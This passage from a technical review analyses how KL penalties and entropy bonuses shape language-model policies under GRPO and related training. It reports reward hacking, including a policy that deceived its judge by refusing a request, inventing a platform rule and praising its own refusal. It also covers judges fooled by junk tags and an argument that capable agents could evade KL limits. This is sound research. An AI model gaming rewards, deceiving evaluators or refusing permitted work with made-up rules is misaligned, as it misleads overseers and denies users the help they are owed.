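| 0 | No limit |

Other trainers leave the penalty out. The task-reward runs in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) set β to zero, and so did DAPO and the code-writing experiments by Rad and colleagues. These examples show that practice varies, but neither they nor Lambert's remark about reasoning setups measures how common each choice is.

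Comparing β between papers can also mislead, because reward and β affect the optimum only through their ratio. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. If a trainer replaces the reference model with the current policy partway through training, the odds can move by the full amount again.

### What GRPO's scaling does to the limit

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its effective reward gap changes as the model improves. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model succeeds with probability p, the gap between a success and a failure becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)). This is at least 2 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

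Mroueh works out where this leads. He treats training as a series of rounds. In each round, the trainer measures the current success rate, uses it to fix the advantages, and then finds the policy that best trades those advantages off against the KL penalty. The optimum has the same form as before, with the scaled gap in place of the raw one. In terms of odds, the success rate after round n is

p(n)/(1 − p(n)) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) · exp(1/(β · √(p(n−1)(1 − p(n−1)) + ε)))

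where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because the reference model stays fixed, each round starts again from the reference odds, and only the exponent changes.

Suppose the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and β is 1. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.3, so the effective reward gap is initially 3.3, and the success rate jumps to 76%. Rewards now vary more, so the gap shrinks to 2.3 and the success rate falls to 53% in the next round. It then falls to 45.2% and settles at 45.3%. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the gap would stay at 1 and the success rate would settle at 23%. The scaling nearly doubles the final success rate because it roughly doubles the effective reward gap.

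Mroueh proves that every such resting point lies above the reference success rate, provided that rate is neither 0 nor 1. But there can be more than one resting point, and one of them is nearly always at a success rate of almost exactly 100%. In this example, a policy that got above about 96.7% would continue to nearly 100%, because rare failures make the scaled gap large enough to outweigh the penalty. With β at 0.1, the first round takes the policy from 10% to above 99.99%, and it stays there. The success rate can also overshoot and fail to settle quickly. With β at 5 and a reference success rate of 0.1%, the first round takes the policy to about 35% and the second returns it to about 0.15%.

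Some of this depends on Mroueh's assumptions that the trainer measures the success rate exactly and solves each round completely. In groups of eight, the division can enlarge the gap by only a limited amount. With success and failure as two actions, the reward has the same average effect as a gap of between 1.86 and √7 (about 2.65), whatever the success rate. With β at 1, the resting point near 100% then disappears, and the success rate settles at about 42%. But with β at 0.04, the log-odds can still move by up to 66, compared with 25 for unscaled rewards.

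Mroueh also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with β at 0.1. Its average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates on individual questions moved closer to the predicted resting points for a while and then stopped, which he attributes to computational and statistical errors. The run doesn't test the limit well, because at this β the recursion predicts nearly 100% success even on a question that the reference model solves once in a million tries. The model's success rate stayed far below that limit, and it was measured on questions the model hadn't trained on.

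### The penalty that GRPO implements

Mroueh analyses the standard KL penalty, but common GRPO code uses a different one. Trainers can't sum over every possible answer, so they estimate the KL divergence from samples. Shah and colleagues show that an estimator can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient, depending on whether the trainer puts it in the reward or the loss.

The simplest estimator of the KL divergence is ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) for the sampled answer. Subtracting β times this estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient on fresh data. Putting the estimate in the loss and differentiating it gives an average gradient of zero, for the same reason that a baseline cancels, so on average it does not pull the policy toward π_ref.

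GRPO puts a different estimator in the loss. With each answer as a single action, its gradient is that of KL(π_ref, π), with the two distributions swapped. GX-Chen and colleagues call this version forward KL. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, reach the same conclusion about the penalty but call it reverse KL, so the names are an unreliable guide. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for the swapped penalty:

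π(a) = β · π_ref(a) / (Λ − r(a))

where Λ is a number, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded answers still keep their reference ratio. But the exponential has gone, and worse answers keep much more probability. With a reference success rate of 10%, β at 0.04 and unscaled rewards, the standard penalty leaves about one failure in 8 billion answers, while the swapped penalty leaves 3.6%. With GRPO's scaling in groups of eight, the swapped penalty still leaves about 1.4%.

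So the penalty in GRPO limits the policy's certainty more than the usual formula suggests, but it gives little protection against a rare behaviour with a high reward. The behaviour with a reference probability of 10⁻⁸ still ends at a probability of 96%. The penalty's restraint also comes mainly from answers that have become rare, each weighted by π_ref(a)/π(a), and a finite batch may contain none of them.

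### The argument that the objective is built to collapse

Whether the KL penalty prevents collapse depends partly on what counts as collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a formal result that it does, because the optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference model does. The result is correct but weak, because a nonzero probability can be tiny. In the first table, at β = 0.04, the model would give C about once in 24 billion answers. Any softmax policy with finite logits also gives every action a nonzero probability, even without a penalty.

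GX-Chen and colleagues set a higher standard, under which a policy is diverse only if it gives high probability to all high-reward answers. They argue that even a policy that perfectly optimises the usual objective fails this standard, for different reasons when rewards are unequal and when they are equal.

Under the optimal policy, the ratio of two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With β at 0.001, a small reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, if the reference model gives them equal probability. Raising β weakens the preference for better answers but leaves more probability on bad ones. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes that a KL penalty towards a uniform reference model reduces to an entropy bonus, so an entropy bonus involves the same trade-off.

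When two responses earn equal reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the ratio of their probabilities in the reference model, whatever the value of β. For example, if the reference model produces one correct solution a thousand times as often as another, so does the optimal policy.

Between these cases, β determines whether the final policy favours the answer that is more likely under the reference model or the one with the higher reward. Two answers are equally likely at the optimum when β equals their reward gap divided by the difference in their reference log-probabilities. For A and B, that is 0.4/ln 6, or about 0.22. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this formula in a simulation with two high-reward regions, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1 but a lower probability under the reference model. The formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the trained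 policy's preference changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise blames the objective, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. The formula supports this when rewards are unequal, but not when they are equal, because every positive β then gives the same ratio. The update rule drives D ahead of E, and the penalised objective opposes that pressure.

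GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the reward, using a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The anchor is the good answer that the reference model gives most often. Every good answer y receives the anchor's reward plus β · ln(π_ref(anchor)/π_ref(y)), which makes all good answers equally likely at the optimum. With β at 0.04, E's reward would rise only from 1 to 1.037, and D and E would end at 50% each.

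In a test of this, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary KL penalty, across a range of β values, all runs but one ended up producing a single number. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often.

The experiment supports MARA better than the explanation for the collapse. The optimal policy writes 1 and 2 in the same ratio as the reference model, so a complete collapse would be optimal only if the reference model almost never wrote one of them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the reference model favoured. Any run that settled on 2 moved against the reference model, which is not optimal at any value of β. Winner-take-all growth and random drift explain such runs better, particularly since the penalty does little to reverse them when β is small. For example, if the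 reference model wrote each number half the time and training had raised 1 to 99.9%, a β of 0.001 would make the adjusted reward of 2 only 0.007 higher than that of 1.

The 2026 summary of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes collapse as "the natural result of correctly matching the optimal target distribution". This is accurate when rewards are unequal and β is small. When rewards are equal, it is accurate only in that the optimum preserves any imbalance in the reference model.

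MARA had smaller effects on a less artificial task. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts, then scored its answers to a separate set of creative questions with a reward model not used in training. GRPO scored 1.32, and MARA scored 1.45 with the standard penalty and 1.60 with the swapped one. GRPO produced an average of 3.96 distinct kinds of answer, and MARA produced 4.14 with the standard penalty and 4.62 with the swapped one. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the 4.62 suggests a real gain. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning didn't improve.

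### The same optimum as Bayesian inference

Three years earlier, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had used the same formula in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* to explain why the penalty preserves diversity. They argue that without a penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text. Better exploration or a reward that perfectly captured human preferences wouldn't prevent this, because the objective doesn't reward keeping a range of outputs.

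The optimal policy under the KL penalty, π*, can be read as a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior, and exp(r(a)/β) is the evidence for each answer a. The log-odds formula is then the rule that posterior log-odds equal prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. Two equally rewarded answers keep the ratio they had under the reference model because the evidence favours neither.

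In this reading, β sets how strongly a difference in reward counts as evidence. With β at 1, a reward gap of 1 counts as evidence of about 2.7 to 1. With β at 0.04, the same gap counts as much as 25 independent pieces of evidence of that strength. That much evidence outweighs almost any prior, so the posterior can look like the collapsed policy that Korbak and colleagues set out to avoid. They acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

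Both papers show that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising KL(π, π*), and both conclude that developers should choose the target distribution deliberately. Korbak and colleagues emphasise that the penalised optimum is more diverse than the result of training with no penalty, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues emphasise that, at common settings, it is much less diverse than a policy that uses every good answer.

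Korbak and colleagues also distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one. If a correct answer was rare in the reference model and stays just as rare after training, the policy has reached its target, and the fix is to change the reward or the reference model. The policy has missed its target if it drops one of two equally rewarded answers that the reference model often gave. Changing the target may not help in that case if sampling and the update rule keep pushing training away from it.

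## How KL penalties perform in training

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty describes where training would end, but real runs stop long before that, so experiments have to test whether a penalty keeps a wrongly rewarded behaviour small. These experiments need two scores for every answer: the reward used in training and a better measure of what the designers wanted. When the first rises while the second falls, researchers call it *reward hacking*.

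### A penalty that works like early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for these tests in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the gold standard, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. As a policy moved away from the reference model, its score from the large model first rose and then fell, while its score from the smaller model kept rising.

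Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence from the reference model, a KL penalty increased the policy's training reward but didn't measurably improve its gold score. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

In the simplest case, where training follows the exact natural gradient, stopping early is exactly equivalent to training with a KL penalty. Each update adds α · r(a) to the logit of answer a, so after t updates from the reference model, the policy is proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(αt · r(a)). This is also the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/(αt). With α at 0.1, stopping after 100 updates gives the same policy as training to the end with β at 0.1. In the first example, both give A 90% of the time. Ordinary gradient updates take a different path because they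 favour common answers over equally good rare ones, so a penalised run can end at a policy that an unpenalised run never reaches.

### Five penalty strengths against a language-model judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with newer models. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. Liu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then used those models as judges in GRPO training, with groups of eight answers and up to 1,200 steps.

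The largest judge that scored answers without reasoning first had 14 billion parameters. Its agreement with the gold standard on held-out examples was about 88 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but this didn't prevent hacking. Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge of any size ended with a high score from that judge and a poor one from gpt-oss-120b, though larger judges generally delayed the decline in the gpt-oss-120b score.

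Liu and colleagues then added a KL penalty, using the 14-billion-parameter judge and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy. They compared β values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the policies hacked the judge in a similar way at every value. They write that policies with β "larger" than 0.01 reached high scores from the training judge. A stronger penalty should make high scores harder to reach, so "larger" may be a slip for "smaller". Either way, they describe the same outcome under the gold standard at all five values.

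All of these penalties were weak. When rewards take two values and groups contain eight answers, GRPO's scaling acts like a reward gap of at least 1.86. With β at 0.1, the standard penalty then lets the odds of a hack grow by a factor of more than 100 million. The failure is roughly what the log-odds formula predicts. A much larger β might have worked, but it would also have held back useful learning.

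The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, can also be fooled. Policies trained on judges that reason before scoring received high scores from it, but the Llama-3.1-8B policy did so by deceiving it. When asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, invented a platform rule that forbade the request, and added a note praising its own refusal. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark. A high gold score therefore doesn't prove that a policy is good. In the penalty experiment, however, the gold score was low, so the judge did detect the problem.

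Liu and colleagues observed that gold scores in the runs with reasoning judges rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, and then much faster. The sampling loop would produce this pattern, because a rare trick is reinforced by few updates until it becomes common.

### A judge that the penalty did protect

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer but was still easy to fool. Without any penalty, the policy learned to write excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised its score while its accuracy fell. For comparison, they trained with an exact rule that checked the final answer.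 The table gives percentage accuracy on test problems.

| Grader and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Exact rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Exact rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

In the second row, the KL penalty turned a collapse into an 18-point gain. Ackermann and colleagues repeated only the smaller model's runs, three times each, so the 18-point figure needs some caution. The gain in the first row is about as large as the variation between runs. The exact rule left much less to hack, and the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. Ackermann and colleagues used a β of 0.05 throughout without tuning it, and a better value might have narrowed the gap to the last column.

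A second experiment compares the penalty with early stopping more directly. Ackermann and colleagues trained three models to follow general instructions, using reward models built from the preferences of GPT-4.1-Nano, which also judged the results. They tuned the strength of each method and stopped every run early, according to its win rate during training. The three models beat the reference answers 12.8%, 21.7% and 44.2% of the time without a penalty, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% of the time with one. Here the penalty improved results beyond what early stopping alone achieved, unless the stopping rule happened to pick poor moments in the unpenalised runs.

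The paper's own method, *gradient regularisation*, drops the reference model and instead subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective. The reasoning is that hacks tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the text greatly changes the reward without a matching change in true quality. The trainer computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same answers, and uses the difference to steer towards flatter regions. In the runs with a judge, the gradient grew longer just as hacking began.

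Gradient regularisation won 59.2% of comparisons with the largest instruction-following model and did best in every row of the table above. The theory behind it is less secure, because the proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong. The three-answer model contains such a region, since a policy that has locked in on a hack has a gradient close to zero. Penalising large gradients would not bring that policy back.

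### Resetting the reference model

A fixed reference model holds back good changes along with bad ones, so some trainers replace it with the current policy at intervals. Each replacement starts the penalty again from zero. If training reaches the optimum in every stage, the policy after k stages is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(k · r(a)/β)

where π_ref is the original reference model. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is the optimum of a single run with β/k. The permitted change in log-odds grows in proportion to the number of stages, so a trainer who keeps resetting has no finite limit at all.

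Suppose the original model produces a hack once in 100 million answers, the hack earns 1, and everything else earns 0. With β at 0.3, one stage can multiply the hack's odds by at most 28. If every stage reaches its optimum, the hack accounts for only 0.6% of answers after four stages, when a trainer could easily miss it, but 15% after five, 83% after six and 99% after seven.

Resetting the reference policy also makes earlier drift permanent. If chance or crowding out has changed the ratio between two equally good answers before a reset, the KL penalty in the next stage pulls the policy toward the new ratio instead of the original one.

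Even so, resets every 200 steps improved Ackermann and colleagues' results in summarising Reddit posts. A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard, and the table gives the percentage of summaries it preferred to the reference summary.

| Policy | Before training | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
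| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Five stages with β at 0.3 allow the same total change as one run at 0.06. After about 1,200 steps the two set-ups had earned similar training rewards, but the gold score was clearly higher with resets, so looser limits don't explain the improvement. Lowering β step by step while keeping the original reference also helped, but less. Ackermann and colleagues think the advantage comes from the end of each stage, when the reward has levelled off and further training moves the policy to a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate. Resets therefore seem to have improved the path the policy took during training, but they also removed the guarantee about where it could end up.

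In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, a study of image generators, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that a reference which follows the policy too closely allows steady drift and makes reward hacking worse. They keep a moving reference but add a second KL penalty, measured against the original model, whose strength adapts to the reward.

A short calculation shows why the second penalty matters. Let β₁ be the strength of the penalty towards the moving reference and β₂ that of the penalty towards the original model. Once the moving reference has caught up with the policy, its pull is zero, and the policy stops changing only where

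π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β₂)

The moving reference affects how training gets there, and the fixed one alone sets the limit.

### Rewards with heavy tails

All the limits so far depend on rewards being bounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what can happen when they aren't. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. If errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. A policy can then earn arbitrarily high reward while its KL divergence from the reference model shrinks towards zero.

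Suppose rewards are positive and, under the reference model, exceed any number t above 1 with probability 1/t². The reference model then gives an answer with a reward above one million only once in a trillion tries. A second policy gives such an answer once in a thousand tries and otherwise copies the reference model. Its average reward is at least 1,000, yet its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.02, close to that of the single step on B in the first example. If the second policy instead departs from the reference model once in a million tries, to give an answer with a reward above a trillion, its average reward is at least a million and the divergence falls to about 0.00004.

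The true quality of the answers hardly changes, because the policy still behaves like the reference model nearly all the time. No choice of β prevents this, because the sum Z in the formula for the best policy becomes infinite, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

By contrast, if the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a KL divergence of K can raise the average error by at most σ · √(2K), which is 0.2σ at a divergence of 0.02.

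It is unclear how often this failure matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. Rewards of 0 or 1 and judge scores from 0 to 9 are bounded, so heavy tails can't explain the hacking that Liu and colleagues saw. A policy would also have to sample the extreme answers before training could reinforce them.

### A reference model that allows the behaviour

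A KL penalty is small if the reference model assigns the bad behaviour a fairly high probability, and it can be small even when the behaviour as a whole looks very strange.

The KL penalty on a long run of bad behaviour can be small if an unlikely opening makes everything after it likely. Suppose the reference model assigns a 1% probability to the first token of some bad behaviour, then 99.9% to each of the next 1,000 tokens. A policy that always behaves this way has a KL divergence of 4.6 for the first token and about 1.0 for the rest combined. With β at 0.04, the penalty is 0.22, which a reward of 1 easily outweighs. If every token were as unlikely as the first, the penalty would be about 184.

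Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell develop this into a general argument in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). They consider a reference model trained to predict how trusted people act. In a situation unlike anything in its data, the model's predictions are uncertain, so it must assign some probability to simple courses of action that those people would never choose. A capable agent could bring about an unfamiliar situation and then follow one of those courses with little increase in KL divergence.

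The argument concerns agents more capable than today's. Cohen and colleagues say current systems are too weak to show the full failure, but they also fine-tuned a language model and regard the result as evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice. The problem comes from the reference model's uncertainty, so more accurate penalties or longer training wouldn't remove it. Removing it would require either a much larger β or a reference model that gives harmful actions a much smaller probability in unfamiliar situations.

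### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Some penalties are weaker than their β suggests because of how the code computes them. The GRPO penalty follows the gradient of the KL divergence with its two distributions swapped (see the previous section). This weakens the penalty most for a behaviour that was very rare at first and has become more common.

The correct penalty pushes against a sampled answer in proportion to ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)), which keeps growing as the answer becomes more common. The GRPO version replaces this logarithm with 1 − π_ref(a)/π(a), which never exceeds 1. In the earlier example, the reference model produces the hack once in 100 million answers. If the hack has reached 50% of answers, then with α = 1 and unscaled rewards, the reward raises its logit by 0.25 in the average update. With β = 0.04, the correct penalty lowers the logit by 0.18, and the GRPO penalty lowers it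 by 0.02.

*On a Few Pitfalls in KL Divergence Gradient Estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes another fault in how KL penalties are implemented. Many implementations compute a separate penalty for each token and differentiate it directly. The resulting gradient omits the effect of early tokens on how far later ones depart from the reference model. For example, if a policy's first token commits it to a strange passage, the penalty discourages the tokens in that passage but does not discourage the first token for leading to it.

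Shah and colleagues found in their experiments that KL penalty set-ups with incorrect gradients could make training unstable, and that set-ups with correct gradients led to better performance on both the training task and other tasks.

The same issue affects the interpretation of the tests above. Ackermann and colleagues used the standard estimate from a common software library and placed it in the loss, so their KL results probably apply to the swapped penalty. The GRPO objective that Liu and colleagues give also has the penalty as a separate term, so their experiment may have tested a weaker penalty than a β of 0.1 implies.

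### Where the penalty helped

The clearest successes come from image generation. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on two automatic scores. The first measures whether the image contains the requested text, and the second, GenEval, measures whether it contains the right objects in the right numbers and positions. Neither measures how good the image looks, and training without a KL penalty produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds.

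The table compares runs of equal length. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training. "Selective penalty" is the method He and colleagues propose, described below.

| Trained on | Method | Trained score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original model | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text | No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Text | KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
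| Text | Selective penalty | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GenEval | No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| GenEval | KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval | Selective penalty | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The ordinary penalty kept image quality slightly above its original level and preserved nearly all the diversity, but the trained score rose less. Since a penalised run also learns more slowly, part of the benefit may again come from early stopping. An unpenalised run halted at a text score of 0.86 might have looked just as good, but the table doesn't include such a run. Slower learning was also a drawback in another test, in which He and colleagues trained the model to draw between one and nine objects and then asked for ten. It succeeded 28% of the time without a penalty, 27% with β at 0.01 and 9% with β at 0.04.

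The selective penalty is better evidence that staying close to the reference model can do more than slow training down. He et al. compare each image's trained score with its scores from two other reward models, and apply the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose trained score looks suspiciously high. They also reset the reference model occasionally and add a diversity bonus, which gives larger updates to good images that differ from the rest of their group. On the text task, this method matched the unpenalised run's trained score without its loss of quality. On GenEval, HPSv3 fell somewhat below the original model's level. Without the diversity bonus, the text score was 0.91 and HPSv3 was 9.22, so the penalty and resets account for only part of the result.

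In the image experiments, reward hacking destroyed something the reference model already did well. Stable Diffusion could make attractive pictures before training, and staying near it preserved that ability. The smallest mathematics model solved 3% of its problems before training, so staying near its reference model mostly hindered learning.

The effect of a KL penalty probably also depends on the kind of reward hack. Strings of brackets and invented tags consist of tokens that are unlikely under the reference model, so the penalty adds up quickly, but a fluent answer that flatters the judge may incur very little penalty.

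The third difference is how the trainers scaled rewards. Liu and colleagues divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, while Ackermann and colleagues, and He and colleagues in the KL comparison above, did not. The division keeps updates large even when a judge's scores barely differ, so the penalty has to counteract them until the end of training. Without the division, even a weak penalty can keep the policy from moving further once the scores converge. He and colleagues found that removing the division reduced hacking slightly even with no penalty, raising HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 on the text task. None of these studies ran the same penalty with and without the division, so they don't show whether the division explains why the penalty failed in one case and worked in the others.

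## Entropy bonuses

With an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, the trainer maximises

J(π) = Σ π(a) · r(a) + τ · H(π)

The policy now gains something from spreading its probability over many answers, so certainty is no longer optimal.

### The best policy with a bonus

The KL divergence from a uniform choice among K answers is ln K − H(π), which is why the bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards uniform choice. Its optimum therefore has the same form, with the reference probabilities left out:

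π*(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / Z

ln(π*(a)/π*(b)) = (r(a) − r(b))/τ

The last column gives A's share in the first example, with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, under a KL penalty of the same strength.

| τ | A | B | C | A with KL penalty, β = τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 20% | 3% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0.004% | 90% |

B was six times as common as A before training, but this has no effect on their probabilities at the optimum. D and E earn the same reward, so they end up equally likely, whereas a KL penalty would preserve their original ratio of 2.5 to 1. Like the KL penalty, the entropy bonus makes the gap between two logits settle at a finite value.

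Training approaches this optimum through an adjusted reward, r(a) − τ · ln π(a), which is higher for rarer answers. If D has reached 97% and E has fallen to 3%, with the wrong answer gone, a bonus with τ = 0.04 returns them to 60% and 40% in about 2,300 average updates (with α = 0.1). With τ = 0.001, this takes about 93,000 updates. In the test where B leads A by a logit gap of 10, a bonus with τ = 0.04 reduces A's recovery time from 275,000 updates to about 145,000. The bonus can reverse lock-in, but the reversal is still slow because of the factor π(a).

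The bonus does not protect against a faulty reward. If the scoring system mistakenly gave C a reward of 2, the best policy at τ = 0.3 would give C 96% of the time. A KL penalty at least discourages behaviour that the reference model almost never shows, whereas an entropy bonus does not distinguish bizarre answers from sensible ones.

### One coefficient for 100,000 tokens

Uniform choice is reasonable among three answers, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, nearly all of which make no sense in a given sentence. Suppose one token is worth 1 more than each of the others. Its probability at the optimum is

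exp(1/τ) / (exp(1/τ) + 99,999)

| τ | Probability of the best token |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.087 | about 50% |
| 0.07 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 99.98% |

At τ = 0.1, each wrong token is about 22,000 times less likely than the right one, but there are so many that together they get 82% of the probability, and the resulting text would be gibberish. Halving τ leaves the bonus with almost no effect. A KL penalty doesn't have this problem, because the reference model already gives nonsense tokens very little probability. If the reference model gives the right token 50%, training with β = 0.1 raises that to 99.995%.

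Trainers commonly use coefficients between 0.001 and 0.01, which do have an effect, although this table implies they should not. This is probably because a single token seldom determines whether a long answer earns its reward. If choosing the best token raises the chance of success by only one percentage point, the reward gap is 0.01 and every τ in the table is divided by 100. The best token then gets 18% of the probability at τ = 0.001 and 99.98% at τ = 0.0005.

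The gap also varies within an answer. It may be close to 1 where the model writes the final number and close to 0 where it chooses between "so" and "therefore". A τ that barely affects the first choice can dominate the second, so no single coefficient suits every position.

### Why entropy falls

Without a bonus, whether entropy rises or falls depends on which answers the updates favour. When steps are small, the average update under the ordinary softmax gradient changes entropy by approximately

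−α · Cov(ln π(a), π(a) · (r(a) − r̄))

where the covariance is over answers drawn from the policy. For the natural gradient, the factor π(a) disappears and leaves the covariance between log-probability and advantage. Cui and colleagues (2025) built their account of entropy loss on this relation in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Entropy falls when the answers that the model already favours are also the ones that earn more than average.

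In the first example, the formula gives a fall in entropy of about 0.025α. Reinforcing B, which is already common, lowers entropy by 0.020α. Discouraging C, which is less common, lowers it by another 0.013α. Reinforcing the rare answer A raises it by only 0.008α.

Hao and colleagues describe the same pattern for tokens and add the remaining case, in which penalising a common mistake raises entropy. They argue that entropy collapses because the two kinds of update that lower it consistently outweigh the two that raise it.

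This tends to happen in language models from the start of policy-gradient training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, points out that a well-trained model's likely answers are already more often correct, which makes the covariance positive. Training on fresh samples doesn't remove this effect, and reusing each batch for several updates amplifies it.

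Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured how reusing batches affects entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Entropy ended at 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. In further runs with four updates per batch, entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with negative or zero advantages. This fits the account above, since the model mostly samples tokens it already favours, and a positive advantage makes them even more likely.

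### Does the covariance predict the fall?

Jin and colleagues also tested the covariance formula in five training set-ups, comparing both versions of the covariance with the actual change in entropy at each step. The rank correlations were generally small. The team suggests that the optimiser is responsible, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, whereas language-model training normally uses AdamW, a variant of Adam. They didn't test this explanation by repeating the runs with plain gradient steps.

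Hao and colleagues found similarly weak correlations but attribute them to a different assumption. The covariance formula applies to the possible next tokens in one context, while Cui and colleagues' estimate assumes entropy is the same across all prompts in a batch. In a given context, the effect of reinforcing a token on entropy depends on ln π(a) + H, where H is the entropy in that context.

How reinforcing a token with 50% probability affects entropy depends on how the other 50% is distributed. If one other token has all of it, ln π(a) + H is zero, so reinforcing the first token has no first-order effect on entropy. If it is spread evenly over 100 tokens, ln π(a) + H is 2.3, and reinforcing the first token lowers entropy. Using one average entropy for the whole batch hides this difference.

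Hao and colleagues' own formula uses the entropy of each context. In training runs with three models, its rank correlation with the true change in entropy was between 0.61 and 0.72, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the covariance estimate. Both derivations assume plain gradient steps, so the optimiser probably isn't the main reason the covariance estimate fails. An independent comparison would be more convincing, because Hao and colleagues were testing their own method against a rival's.

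The covariance formula is correct for the average small step of a policy with separate logits, but Jin and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt that an estimate from a mixed batch can identify which tokens cause entropy to fall. Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues, ignores the updates for a few tokens with high covariance. A control that ignored the same proportion of positive-advantage tokens at random reached nearly the same average accuracy on mathematics, 44.9% compared with 45.0%. Clip-Cov did keep entropy higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.06, so its choice of tokens had some effect.

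### Fixed bonuses in training

Jin and colleagues tried fixed bonuses with the same 7-billion-parameter model. A coefficient of 0.001 reduced the collapse, but doubling it to 0.002 made entropy rise continuously in the later stages of training. The vocabulary example showed a similar sensitivity to the coefficient. A negative coefficient of −0.001, which rewards certainty, made the collapse worse.

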